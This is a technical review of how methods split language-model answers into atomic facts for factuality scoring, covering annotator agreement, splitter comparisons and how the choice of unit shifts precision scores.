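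Semantic integrity conflicts with indivisibility in a similar way. The WiCE sentence about Elisabeth Murdoch founding a company after she left BSkyB keeps its meaning only if some unit contains both events and the word "after". Verifiability sets a lower limit on size, because very small units tend to be common knowledge. That limit depends on the reader, since most people know that Seoul is in South Korea but fewer know that Gongju is.

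Requiring verifiability also excludes claims that Russell's definition allows. "He is successful at being a producer" attributes a property to an individual, and Wanner and colleagues include it among their hand-made units. Zhang and colleagues would presumably call it an opinion, since their example of an opinion is "Stephen Hawking is the greatest scientist in history".

Schmidt and colleagues describe a trade-off between independence and simplicity, and the list also includes both, under the names context independence and indivisibility. In one of their examples, a text mentions "her car" without making clear who "she" is. An annotator can leave the owner unidentified in a short fact about the car, but must choose one to write a standalone fact.

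The two groups that follow Russell also end up with units of very different sizes. Zhang and colleagues' annotators went through 500 answers to Chinese questions, classified 2,484 of the 2,907 sentences as factual, and divided those into 4,956 claims, or about two per sentence. Wanner and colleagues split 21 sentences by hand and got an average of about eight units per sentence. The comparison is rough because their sentences come from dense English biographies, which contain more facts per sentence than ordinary answers do. But a fourfold gap is too large for the shared definition to be constraining unit size much.

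Tests on language models support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues gave several models the definition and compared their claims with the annotators', counting two claims as a match if their wording was nearly the same. The open model Llama3-8B reached an F1 score of 19 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of the model's claims that match with the share of the annotators' claims that it finds). Three worked examples raised this to 44, and training on 350 annotated answers raised it to 64. Some of the gain probably comes from learning the expected format and style of Chinese. But GPT-3.5, which handled Chinese better at the start, also improved with examples, from 28 to 36. The models needed to see how these annotators split text because the definition did not specify it.

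Schmidt and colleagues regard disagreement as a sign of incomplete guidelines. They propose software that shows several people's splits side by side, so that a team can find the ambiguous cases and revise its guidelines until its members agree. This could give one team a workable convention, but another team could settle on a different one, and a convention for German administrative documents would not necessarily suit biographies or research reports.

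### Choosing a unit for its use

Some researchers choose a unit that suits their task rather than the smallest possible fact. For example, *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) evaluates personal assistants and doesn't calculate a factuality score. It tests whether an assistant notices that a reasonable request conflicts with what it knows about the user. A user might ask for a seafood restaurant to visit with a friend who is allergic to shellfish, and the assistant has to find the relevant facts in a store of about 2,000 per user.

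To build the store, GPT-5.4-mini writes short background passages and splits each into two to five atomic facts. The prompt defines "atomic" as "one indivisible stored knowledge unit" and explicitly not as the shortest possible fragment. The model should separate two claims only if someone could store or retrieve them independently. All the time details of a scheduled event stay in one fact. If one fact contains another, the model keeps only the more informative one, so it would keep "Harry was born in London" and drop "Harry was born".

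The task also limits how much a single fact can contain. No fact may reveal on its own whether the request causes a conflict, because the dataset tests whether an assistant can combine several facts. In one case, a user wants to register for an exam at 19:00. Their workshop ends at 18:10, they have to collect identification documents from a hotel by 18:30, and the exam centre is 45 minutes away. Each fact is useful in the store, but none of them alone rules out the exam.

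A task makes it possible to test the units. Kim and colleagues checked whether the facts for each request were sufficient and unambiguous, and discarded the requests that failed. A general definition of atomicity can't be tested this way. But the prompt still contains the word "indivisible" and leaves the model to determine what counts as one coherent claim.

PACE's rule would also cause problems in a factuality score. If a unit combines a date with a start time and an end time, one wrong time makes the whole unit false. This doesn't matter in a store, where entries receive no verdict. An evaluator therefore has to choose units that suit the purpose of the score. Wanner and colleagues want to locate errors precisely, which favours small units. VeriScore's units have to work as web searches, so it keeps events together with their times and places. Kamoi and colleagues seem to have cared little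 about reaching the smallest unit for WiCE. According to Wanner and colleagues, the WiCE guidelines for checking splits include a subclaim that could be split further and tell annotators to ignore this.

On this view, the lack of a single definition is not a serious problem, because each purpose can have its own unit. But scores based on different units are not directly comparable, even if they are all called factual precision.

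### Can a score identify the right split?

Another approach is to score the methods for splitting text into units and choose the one that scores best. Wanner and colleagues propose DecompScore, the average number of units per text that the original sentences support. It uses FActScore's verifier, but checks each unit against the sentence it came from instead of Wikipedia. Their Russellian splitter scores well above the others.

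That result depends on a prior decision that smaller units are better. If two splits of a sentence are both faithful and complete, the one with more units always gets the higher DecompScore. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what the best score for a text would be, because no reference splits exist, so they also look at examples. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, points out that a splitter could also raise its score by repeatedly paraphrasing the same true claim.

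Huang replaces the single count with three measures. Completeness is the probability, according to a trained model, that the units taken together cover the original claim. Correctness is the share of units that the original supports. Semantic entropy is meant to penalise repetition. A program puts two units in the same cluster $C$ if either entails the other, takes $P(C)$ as the share of units in that cluster, and calculates

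$$-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C).$$

The sentence "Harry was born in London in 1980" shows how this works. The figures below follow from the formula, with natural logarithms:

| Claim units | Clusters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Harry was born in London in 1980" | 1 | 0 |
| "Harry was born in London"; "Harry was born in 1980" | 2 | 0.69 |
| "Harry was born"; "Harry was born in London"; "Harry was born in 1980" | 1 | 0 |

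Both longer statements in the last row entail "Harry was born", so all three fall into one cluster. A single trivial unit thus brings the score back down to that of an unsplit sentence. Clustering solves the problem of paraphrases but doesn't determine where to stop splitting. If none of $n$ units entails another, the entropy is $\log n$, which rises with $n$. Splitting Collins's birthday into a month, a day and a year would raise the entropy.

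High entropy can also come from a bad split. The small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an entropy of 2.62, far above every other system Huang tested, but only 11% of its units were correct. Completeness and correctness scores can reveal such failures. However, an uncut sentence gets full marks on both, as it does on the quality checks on Claim-Split, so these scores cannot determine how large a unit should be.

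The notion of an atomic claim comes from the data Huang used to train the measures. The language model Qwen 3-32B repeatedly split summaries of Wikipedia articles until each claim produced only one claim when split. Huang treats these final claims as "non-splittable". A language model then checked the results for completeness, correctness and overlap. The trained measures classified 99% of test examples correctly, but those examples came from the same procedure, so the result shows that the measures reproduce the procedure well but not whether Qwen stopped splitting in the right place.

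These measures can therefore detect a split that invents, omits or repeats something, but their standard for a properly sized unit comes from the people or models that produced them. The logarithmic measure of atomicity that Lu and colleagues use has the same limitation, because someone has to count the pieces of information before taking the logarithm.

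## How much do annotators disagree about the units?

Two annotators can score the same answer differently because they divide it into different units or because they disagree about whether the evidence supports a unit. In a boundary disagreement, one annotator might keep "Harry Marsh founded the Elm Quartet in Leeds in 2004" as one unit while another splits it into two, one for the place and one for the year. In a verdict disagreement, both might use the same two units, but only one might accept "formed over the winter of 2003–04" as support for the year.

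Agreement on verdicts is easier to measure than agreement on units. Annotators label the same list of units, and a researcher counts how often the labels match. If each annotator wrote a separate list, there would be no shared items to compare, so researchers usually settle the list first. Most published agreement figures for factuality scores therefore cover only verdicts.

### Verdicts on a settled list

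FActScore reports agreement rates of 96%, 90% and 88% for the tenth of its biographies that two people labelled. These raw percentages include agreement by chance. If the doubly labelled facts had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, the corresponding kappas would be roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73.

Mistakes caused 21% of the disagreements, and subjective facts caused another 21%. A further 16% concerned facts that Wikipedia made very likely but did not state. Others depended on how strict the annotator was. For example, one answer described a building as the first in Edmonton with LEED certification, a standard for green buildings, whereas Wikipedia described it as the first to achieve LEED Gold status. Splitting the sentence further would not help an annotator decide whether that is close enough.

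Agreement was lower for WiCE, with an alpha of 0.62, but the task was harder. Five crowd workers judged each subclaim and could choose "partially supported" as a third label. Kamoi and colleagues had also used a model to remove sentences that the evidence obviously supported. In a sample of the remaining subclaims with at least partial support, more than half required some inference from the evidence.

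Both studies fixed the units before anyone labelled them, so neither figure measures agreement on unit boundaries. To test whether two teams would reach the same score, a study would need each team to divide the text as well as label the units.

FActScore's closest measure of disagreement about unit boundaries is how often annotators split or merged facts in the model's draft. This compares a person with a model, and the person started from the model's list. Two people dividing the text from scratch would probably differ more.

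### People dividing the same text

Few studies have measured how much people agree when they independently divide a text into claims. The clearest comparison is in *PropSegmEnt* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022), which measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. Three trained raters marked every proposition in sentences from Wikipedia and news articles by selecting the words that express it, rather than writing new sentences. For example, one sentence says that the Andy Warhol Museum "in his hometown, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania" has a large art collection, and one of its propositions is that Warhol came from Pittsburgh.

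Chen and colleagues counted two propositions as a match if their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of words that both raters marked divided by the number that either marked. Each proposition could match only one from the other rater. The average F1 score was 0.57. Sentences in the corpus contain about four propositions each, so this is roughly the score two raters would get if each marked four propositions and a little over two of them matched.

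For each sentence, the researchers then kept the rater's list with the most propositions that the other raters had also marked. Three raters judged whether another document on the same subject entailed each proposition, with a kappa of 0.84. People agreed much more about the evidence than about the units. F1 and kappa are not on the same scale, but F1 does not correct for chance, so it probably makes agreement on boundaries look higher than kappa would.

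Some of the boundary disagreement is about which words to mark rather than granularity. If one rater marks six words and another marks the same six plus two more, the two spans have a similarity of 0.75 and do not match, even if both raters have the same fact in mind. The researchers' estimate of human performance falls from an F1 of 67 out of 100 to 44 if a match requires exactly the same words. *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (2020) also uses Jaccard similarity to compare annotators' text spans, on the grounds that exact proposition boundaries "may be somewhat subjective".

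Agreement figures help in judging language models. The best model that Zhang and colleagues trained matched their annotators' claims with an F1 of 64. They do not report how well the annotators matched one another, so it is hard to tell whether 64 is poor or close to the limit set by human disagreement. Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that the limit could be well below 100, although the two studies used different languages and matching rules.

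### Older evidence from summaries

Researchers who evaluated summaries faced the same problem long before language models wrote the texts. In *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, Teufel and van Halteren divided summaries into "factoids", which they found by comparing many summaries of one news article, as in the Pyramid method.

They measured agreement on two tasks, using 20 summaries of an article about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. In one task, two annotators each created a list of factoids. In the other, they worked from an agreed list and marked which factoids each summary contained. The annotators first worked independently, then saw a list of their differences, which they could use to correct slips but could not discuss.

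| Task | Kappa, working independently | Kappa, after correcting slips |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the list of factoids | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Finding listed factoids in summaries | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The gap is in the same direction as in PropSegmEnt but smaller, and it narrows once the annotators correct their slips. Part of the disagreement about units therefore came from carelessness rather than a difference of opinion.

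Teufel and van Halteren found it difficult to calculate a fair kappa for the factoid lists. In one case, one annotator had a single factoid saying that Iraq would leave the country soon or when the situation stabilised, while the other had split it in two. They paired the broad factoid with each of the narrower ones. For each pair, they compared whether each annotator had marked their own factoid as present in each summary.

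Their illustration has five summaries. One annotator finds the broad factoid in three of them. The other splits it in two, finding one narrow factoid in one of those three summaries and the second in the other two. The annotators agree about which summaries mention the withdrawal, but the comparison still gives three disagreements out of ten, all caused by the split. For this example alone, their formula gives a kappa of about 0.39, so the overall kappa of 0.70 implies that differences like this were fairly uncommon.

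However, the conditions were favourable. The annotators had ten pages of guidelines and appear to have been the two researchers. The result also comes from a single article. Most importantly, the annotators had other summaries to guide the splitting, unlike someone dividing a single chatbot answer. Even so, the list depended on the summaries available, and for both articles studied it was still growing when the summaries ran out.

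*Formal and functional assessment of the pyramid method for summary content evaluation* (2009) also measures separately how reliably annotators create content units and how reliably they find them in new summaries.

People can divide text consistently when the units are defined by grammar. In *Developing a Guideline for the Labovian-Structural Analysis of Oral Narratives in Japanese* (2026), three annotators split Japanese interviews into clauses and reached a kappa of 0.80. In *Extending Automatic Discourse Segmentation for Texts in Spanish to Catalan* (2017), two experienced linguists divided 20 Catalan texts into discourse segments, which are often shorter than a sentence, and agreed on 264 of 287 boundaries (92%).

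Dividing text into clauses or discourse segments is easier in one respect than dividing it into claims, because the segments generally follow one another and annotators only have to decide where to cut. Claims can overlap. For example, "Marsh founded the quartet in Leeds" and "Marsh founded the quartet in 2004" share a subject and verb, so an annotator must decide how much of the original sentence to repeat in each. High agreement on clauses is therefore weak evidence that people would agree on atomic facts.

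### The German administrative documents

Schmidt and colleagues studied the kind of atomic facts that factuality scores use. They annotated 13 German administrative documents from the online platform service-bw by hand, turning each into a list of short sentences. Two people independently annotated three of the documents. The written guidelines explained how to handle pronouns and similar references, conditionals and conjunctions. Seven language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral, received these guidelines and annotated 800 documents from the same platform.

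Because annotators wrote the facts in their own words, the researchers could not simply compare marked words. They used this procedure instead:

1. A model called SBERT turns each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A program calculates the cosine similarity of every fact on one list to every fact on the other. Facts with similar meanings should score high.
3. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total similarity.
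4. The program discards pairs whose similarity falls below a threshold.
5. It calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two lists from the pairs that remain.

The third step considers all the pairs together because taking the best pair first can spoil the rest. Suppose the similarities between facts A1 and A2 on one list and B1 and B2 on the other are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
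| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Pairing A1 with B1 first leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.2. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6.

If the lists contain $a$ and $b$ facts and $m$ pairs remain, Jaccard similarity in its usual form is

$$J = \frac{m}{a+b-m}.$$

Suppose a document says, "Applicants must enclose a photo and a birth certificate. If the applicant is under 18, a parent must sign." One annotator writes one fact for each sentence. A second annotator splits the first sentence into two facts, one about the photo and one about the certificate, and writes the same conditional as the first annotator. The conditionals match, but the first annotator's fact about both enclosures can pair with only one of the two shorter facts. $J$ is 2/3 if that pair passes the threshold and 1/4 if it fails.

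The measure therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Schmidt and colleagues chose the one that best reproduced matches made by people. They also tried three other ways of representing the facts, but SBERT came closest to the human matches. One-to-one matching also limits the score when two lists differ in granularity. There can be no more pairs than facts on the shorter list, so if one annotator writes twice as many facts as the other, $J$ cannot exceed 1/2 even if the lists contain the same information. This limit is reasonable for measuring boundary agreement, but a low score doesn't mean the annotators understood the document differently.

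Agreement still varied widely after several revisions of the guidelines, whether between two people, two models, or a person and a model. Annotators differed most in how finely they divided conjunctions and conditionals. They also differed on whether to repeat a condition or a name in every fact that depends on it, which is a matter of context rather than granularity. The models often merged separate facts, left out conditions or made statements too general.

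The evidence that people disagree comes from only three documents, so one unusual document or annotator could have strongly affected it. Schmidt and colleagues show the agreement scores in a figure but give no values in the text, and "highly variable" could describe anything from mostly good agreement with a few failures to mostly poor agreement. Some differences between models may reflect weak German or failure to follow instructions rather than an unclear definition. The study is good evidence that detailed guidelines don't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't establish how much disagreement is typical. It also gives some reason to doubt the researchers' hope that further revision will get annotators to agree, since several rounds had not done so, though they were still developing the software meant to help.

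### Models dividing clinical notes

*FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) compared models on a much larger scale, using four to split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into facts. All four received the same prompt, adapted from FActScore's, with two worked examples by a medical expert. The table gives the average number of facts per sentence for two of the four types of note. The last column comes from an expert review of 20 notes, which left out o1-mini.

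| Model | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries | Facts rated atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.37 | 1.30 | 88% |
| o1-mini | 2.42 | 1.55 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.05 | 0.98 | 81% |
| Llama3-8B | 1.58 | 0.60 | 74% |

For discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as Llama3-8B. The counts were closer for nursing notes, which are much shorter. For each note, Munnangi and colleagues also divided the standard deviation of the four models' fact counts by their mean. The median ratio was 0.45 for discharge summaries and 0.21 for nursing notes.

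Llama3-8B's low count comes largely from omissions, so the 2.6-fold gap is not entirely a difference in granularity. The model produced facts for only about 20% of the sentences in discharge summaries. It averaged 0.60 facts per sentence across all sentences, or about three for each sentence it covered, although some may have been repeats because the model sometimes got stuck in a loop.

Comparing GPT-4o with o1-mini is a better test because their facts for discharge summaries were about equally accurate and complete, with F1 scores of 86.8 and 86.7. But o1-mini produced 19% more facts, and most of that difference probably comes from finer splitting or repetition.

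The atomicity ratings also don't measure agreement about boundaries, because the experts judged facts that a model had already written and did not divide the notes themselves. Their guidelines define an atomic fact as a sentence that presents "exactly one fact", which leaves each reviewer to decide what one fact is. In the guidelines' example, "Pleural effusion is left sided and increased from last scan" fails because it gives both the location and the change. The paper gives no figure for agreement between reviewers on these ratings. For verdicts, clinical experts judging whether one text entailed another reached a kappa of 0.67, lower than the 0.84 in PropSegmEnt, so even with a settled list of units, agreement on verdicts depends on the kind of text.

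## How far does the choice of unit move a precision score?

In biographies, replacing one workable splitter with another moves a model's factuality score by a few percentage points and seldom changes its rank. Scoring whole sentences instead of subclaims can lower the score by more than 20 points. When splitters also differ in what they leave out, their scores for the same answers can be 50 points apart.

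### The same biographies under seven splitters

In the best-controlled test, Wanner and colleagues split the same 6,000 biographies into units in seven ways. Min and colleagues had released these biographies, one by each of 12 language models for each of 500 people. The same verifier, which uses the open model LLaMA and passages from Wikipedia, judged all the units, so any difference in a model's score across the seven methods comes from the splitting step.

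Five of the splitters are prompts for GPT-3.5: FActScore's, the same prompt with one fixed example instead of seven, a version with a longer instruction, WiCE's, and the Russellian one. A sixth prompt adds a grammatical parse of the sentence. The seventh, PredPatt, is a program that extracts verbs and their arguments from a parse; GPT-3.5 then turns the fragments into sentences. The table gives averages over the 12 models. DecompScore again counts the units that the original sentence supports.

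| Splitter | Units per biography | DecompScore | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
| FActScore, one fixed example | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3 |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| FActScore, longer instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| FActScore | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| Prompt with a parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| WiCE | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 |

Apart from PredPatt's, the averages lie within 2.3 points of one another. They don't rise or fall steadily as the units get smaller. The Russellian splitter produces more than twice as many units as WiCE's, yet both average 33.0. In *DecMetrics*, Huang states that if two models split the same claim into different numbers of units, the scores will differ. They often do, but different counts can also produce the same fraction.

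PredPatt produces about as many units as FActScore's splitter but scores 11 points lower, so granularity explains little of its low score. Many of its units are bad. For example, it turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", which a Wikipedia passage is unlikely to state. The original sentences supported only 86% of PredPatt's units, compared with 96% or more for the Russellian, FActScore and WiCE splitters.

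The choice of splitter changes the scores of individual models more than it changes the averages. With PredPatt excluded, the score for Alpaca 13B, a small open model, ranges from 35.1 to 41.1 depending on the splitter, and GPT-4's ranges from 51.1 to 56.1. The Russellian and WiCE splitters tie on average partly by coincidence, because their differences on individual models cancel out over the 12 models. For example, the Russellian splitter gives GPT-4 a score 3.7 points lower than WiCE's does, and Alpaca 13B a score 3.8 points higher.

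Some of WiCE's low scores probably arise because the original FActScore program lowers the score of any answer with fewer than 10 units, even if all of them are supported. The three Alpaca models write short biographies, which WiCE's splitter cuts into only about 11 units on average, so many of them must have fewer than 10. WiCE's splitter also scores furthest below FActScore's on these models, by 3.2 to 5.7 points.

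A second set of results fits this explanation. Wanner and colleagues recalculated the scores after removing units that the original sentence did not support. For the Alpaca models, this removed at most about 0.1 WiCE units per biography, but the gap between WiCE's splitter and FActScore's shrank to between 0.6 and 1.2 points. Removing so few units should hardly change the scores, so the new ones appear to omit the length penalty, although Wanner and colleagues do not say so. Averaged over all 12 models, the new scores are 38.0 for FActScore's splitter, 37.2 for WiCE's and 35.6 for the Russellian one.

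The finest splitter has the lowest score of the prompted methods in the second set. This is surprising, because trivially true units such as "He was born" should raise precision. The Russellian units may be harder to verify, or they may separate errors that larger units combine. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used one verifier, only English biographies and, apparently, a single run of each splitter. Reducing the number of examples in FActScore's prompt changed the score of Vicuna 13B, another open model, by 1.6 points but hardly changed the average, so a difference of a point or two for one model may mean very little.

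*VetScore* (2026), which scores long answers to veterinary questions, gives another reason not to exaggerate the effect of imperfect splits. It checked the splits of 120 segments and found problems in 11. Correcting these by hand and rerunning the rest of the pipeline changed the scores of the 11 segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. But only three of the 11 had not been fully split. The test measures the effect of occasional mistakes under one convention, and a different convention would change many more segments.

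### Do models keep their ranks?

Four splitters rank the 12 models in the same order: FActScore's, its version with a longer instruction, the Russellian splitter and the prompt with a parse. With one fixed example instead of seven, the two Vicuna models swap places. WiCE's splitter produces two swaps between neighbouring models. Only PredPatt changes the top of the ranking, moving GPT-4 down to third. The table shows some of the scores from Wanner and colleagues.

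| Model | Russellian | FActScore | WiCE | PredPatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.1 | 55.9 | 54.8 | 35.6 |
| ChatGPT | 48.2 | 52.2 | 51.4 | 36.8 |
| Alpaca 65B | 44.0 | 46.9 | 42.8 | 36.5 |
| InstructGPT | 40.1 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 31.5 |
| Alpaca 13B | 38.9 | 40.8 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
| StableLM 7B | 13.8 | 13.5 | 11.6 | 8.2 |

The models keep their order mainly because their scores differ so much. GPT-4 and StableLM 7B are 42 points apart with FActScore's splitter, and no reasonable change of unit could close that gap. Models with closer scores can switch places. Alpaca 65B leads InstructGPT by 3.9 points with the Russellian splitter but trails it by 0.4 with WiCE's. The length penalty may explain this reversal, since Alpaca 65B regains the lead in the second set of scores.

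Comparing two models' scores is riskier when the scores come from different splitters. InstructGPT scores higher than Alpaca 13B with all seven splitters. But if one paper scored InstructGPT with the Russellian splitter (40.1) and another scored Alpaca 13B with FActScore's (40.8), a reader comparing the papers would wrongly rank Alpaca 13B higher.

How refusals are handled can affect the score as much as the choice of splitter. Min and colleagues left refusals out and scored ChatGPT at 60.4 and GPT-4 at 59.9. Wanner and colleagues, using the same kind of verifier and FActScore's prompt, kept refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information" and got 52.2 and 55.9. ChatGPT refused 14% of the prompts in the earlier human evaluation. If it refused as often here, giving each refusal a zero would lower its 60.4 to about 52, which would account for nearly all of the difference.

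Ranking systems is also easier than scoring a single text. Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of unit on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already scored: RefChecker's triples, VeriScore's event-sized claims and their own triples with qualifiers. When all three methods used the same large model, their scores correlated with the human scores at 0.88 or 0.89. Even so, the average error for a biography was 8.5 points with triples, 9.0 with VeriScore's claims and 8.2 with qualified triples, so the choice of unit changed the error by less than a point.

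### Why a score moves

Splitting a sentence into claims can change a precision score in two ways. It can change the precision of the sentence itself, as in the example of Harry's birth, where one wrong year gives 0, 1/2 or 2/3 depending on the split. It can also change how much the sentence counts towards the total.

The first effect occurs only in sentences that contain an error, and most of it comes from mixed sentences. For ChatGPT, 40% of sentences are mixed, so a new splitter that raised the precision of each mixed sentence by 0.1 would raise the average over all sentences by 0.04.

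The second effect can change the score even when every sentence keeps its own precision. Suppose a text has $S$ sentences, and sentence $i$ has $n_i$ units, of which a share $p_i$ is supported. The precision of all the units pooled together is

$$P = \frac{\sum_i n_i p_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $S$ turns this into the mean of $np$ over the mean of $n$. By the definition of covariance, the mean of $np$ equals $\bar n\,\bar p + \operatorname{Cov}(n,p)$, so

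$$P = \bar p + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n,p)}{\bar n}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the unweighted mean of the sentences' precisions, and the covariance also divides by $S$. The second term is positive if sentences with more units are also more accurate.

Take two sentences, the first fully supported and the second half supported. Their mean precision is 0.75. The pooled score depends on how many units each one has:

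| Units in first sentence ($p=1$) | Units in second sentence ($p=0.5$) | Supported | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the mean number of units is 4 and the covariance is 0.5, so the score rises by 0.5/4, or 0.125. The last row has three times as many units as the first but the same score. If a splitter multiplies every sentence's unit count by the same factor and leaves each sentence's precision unchanged, the pooled score stays the same. A large increase in the number of units can therefore have little effect. The effect depends on whether the splitter cuts accurate sentences more finely than inaccurate ones.

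The formula also gives a rough estimate of how large the second effect can be. The extra term equals $r \cdot s_p \cdot s_n/\bar n$, where $r$ is the correlation between unit count and precision, and $s_n$ and $s_p$ are their standard deviations. If the standard deviation of unit counts is half their mean, the standard deviation of sentence precision is 0.35 and the correlation is 0.2, the score shifts by 0.035, or 3.5 points. These inputs are invented, but the result is similar in size to the differences between workable splitters in the biography experiment.

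In biographies, sentences that divide into more claims are plausibly also more accurate. Min and colleagues found that precision falls from the beginning of a biography to the end for all three systems they studied. They suggest that facts such as nationality and profession, which tend to come early, also appear more often in training data, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. An opening sentence that lists someone's nationality and three professions is easy to get right and easy to divide. A splitter that separates every item in the list therefore gives more weight to the sentence most likely to be correct.

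The same formula applies to whole answers in place of sentences. FActScore averages the precision of each answer, so a long biography counts no more than a short one. Suppose one biography has 10 units at 90% precision and another has 40 units at 50%. Averaging the two precisions gives 70%, but pooling all 50 units gives 58%. Two evaluators can therefore report scores 12 points apart from the same units and verdicts.

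### Whole sentences and subclaims

Sentence-level scoring counts each sentence as one unit, which removes the second effect. It maximizes the first effect, because every mixed sentence scores 0 under the strict rule.

WiCE shows the size of the difference on real text, because Kamoi and colleagues derived the sentence labels from the subclaim labels. The evidence and the annotators' judgments are therefore identical at both levels. In the development set, the percentages were:

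| Unit | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaim | 55.8 | 18.2 | 25.9 |
| Sentence | 33.0 | 54.7 | 12.3 |

When only full support counts, precision falls from 55.8% for subclaims to 33.0% for whole sentences. The 22.8-point difference comes from supported subclaims in sentences that also contain something unsupported. If every sentence had the same number of subclaims, about 42% of the subclaims in the partially supported sentences would be fully supported.

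The drop would be larger if errors were scattered at random. With three independent subclaims per sentence, each with a 55.8% chance of support, only $0.558^3$, or about 17%, of sentences would be fully supported. Variation in the number of subclaims can't explain the gap, because every sentence in WiCE has at least two, and even with exactly two each, independence predicts 31%. Independence also predicts that under 2% of sentences would be completely unsupported with three subclaims each, or 7% with two, but the actual figure is 12.3%. Support and errors both cluster within sentences, presumably because a cited article often covers either most of a sentence or none of it.

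A strict sentence-level score falls less when errors cluster in a few sentences, so clustering can change which of two texts scores higher. Suppose two answers each have ten sentences with four facts per sentence, and each answer has ten errors. Both have an atomic precision of 75%, but the sentence-level score is 70% if the errors all fall in three sentences and 0 if every sentence has one. Wanner and colleagues did not test whole sentences, so the stable ranks in their experiment do not show that ranks would stay the same under this larger change of unit.

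WiCE's 22.8-point gap is not typical of ordinary text, because Kamoi and colleagues kept only 16.3% of the original sentences. They filtered out the most obviously supported sentences and those that Claim-Split had left whole, for which the sentence and subclaim labels would always agree. If they had discarded one fully supported sentence for each one they kept, with the same average number of subclaims, putting these back would raise support to 77.9% for subclaims and 66.5% for sentences, halving the gap.

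The unit also affects how much a score drops when the task is harder. PerplexityAI can search the web, but its precision still fell when the subject of the biography was less well known. Min and colleagues report a relative drop of 50% for rare subjects at the atomic level and 64% at the sentence level.

The second drop is again much smaller than independent errors would produce. PerplexityAI's biographies have 4.2 facts per sentence. If each fact's chance of being right halved and errors were independent, a sentence's chance of being entirely right would fall to $0.5^{4.2}$, about 5% of its earlier value. It fell only to 36%, which independent errors would produce if sentences had roughly 1.5 facts each. This estimate is approximate because sentences vary in length, but like the WiCE results, it suggests that the facts in a sentence tend to be right or wrong together.

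### Does a better split have more units?

Wanner and colleagues argue that a split should be faithful to the sentence, cover everything in it and be as fine as possible. They illustrate this with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". In reality, Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so the splits in their example would receive very different scores:

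| Split | Fault | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Leaves out most of the sentence | 1/1 |
| French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | Too coarse | 0/2 |
| Mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | None | 2/4 |

The last split would get the highest DecompScore because it has the most supported units, and in this case that seems right. It shows which parts of the sentence are wrong, and none of its units overlap. The Russellian splitter's DecompScore of 42.3, more than double the 20.0 for WiCE's splitter, is therefore some evidence that the Russellian splitter finds more of the individual claims in a biography.

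But the gap comes almost entirely from the number of units. The original sentences supported 98.1% of the units from WiCE's splitter and 96.0% of the Russellian ones, so WiCE's splitter does slightly better on faithfulness alone. Wanner and colleagues also say the best estimate of a text's "true" factual precision is the score from the best split. This assumes a text has a true precision before anyone chooses the units. The sentence about Babbage makes two correct claims and two false ones only if we count his nationality and his occupations separately.

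Medical advice is a clearer case of more units being worse. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compared splitters on 300 answers to medical questions. The answers were doctors' replies from an online forum that a language model had rewritten, adding explanations and expressions of sympathy. The paper's own splitter, also called MedScore, uses a prompt designed to keep conditions attached to the advice that depends on them. The last three columns each give the percentage of claims supported by a different source.

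| Splitter | Claims per answer | GPT-4o's own knowledge | Doctor's original reply | Medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32.0 | 80.9 | 45.3 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70.5 | 93.4 | 63.0 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 81.9 | 94.4 | 65.2 |

The splitters' scores on the same answers differ by 50 points when GPT-4o judges the claims from its own knowledge. The gap is far larger than in biographies, and unit size explains only part of it. FActScore's splitter also extracts remarks such as "I spoke to your doctor", which GPT-4o cannot confirm. VeriScore leaves out such remarks, along with many pieces of actual advice. It found no claims in 14.7% of the answers, and Huang and colleagues excluded those answers from its average. The gap shrinks to 13.5 points when the claims are checked against the doctor's reply, partly because the reply contains many of the same remarks.

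Two annotators checked the units from three of the answers and agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.68). They considered only 14 of the 75 units from FActScore's splitter valid, compared with 28 of 39 from MedScore and 9 of 10 from VeriScore. FActScore's invalid units included repetitions, advice missing its original condition, and claims with unclear references.

DecompScore would still count many of those units, including the repetitions. In another example, FActScore's splitter turned a short answer about losing weight quickly into a list that included "The recommendation is not being made". The answer supports that statement, but no medical source could confirm it. The sample was very small, at three answers, and the researchers were judging their own method with their own list of faults, but the result still shows that a higher count of supported units doesn't guarantee a better split.

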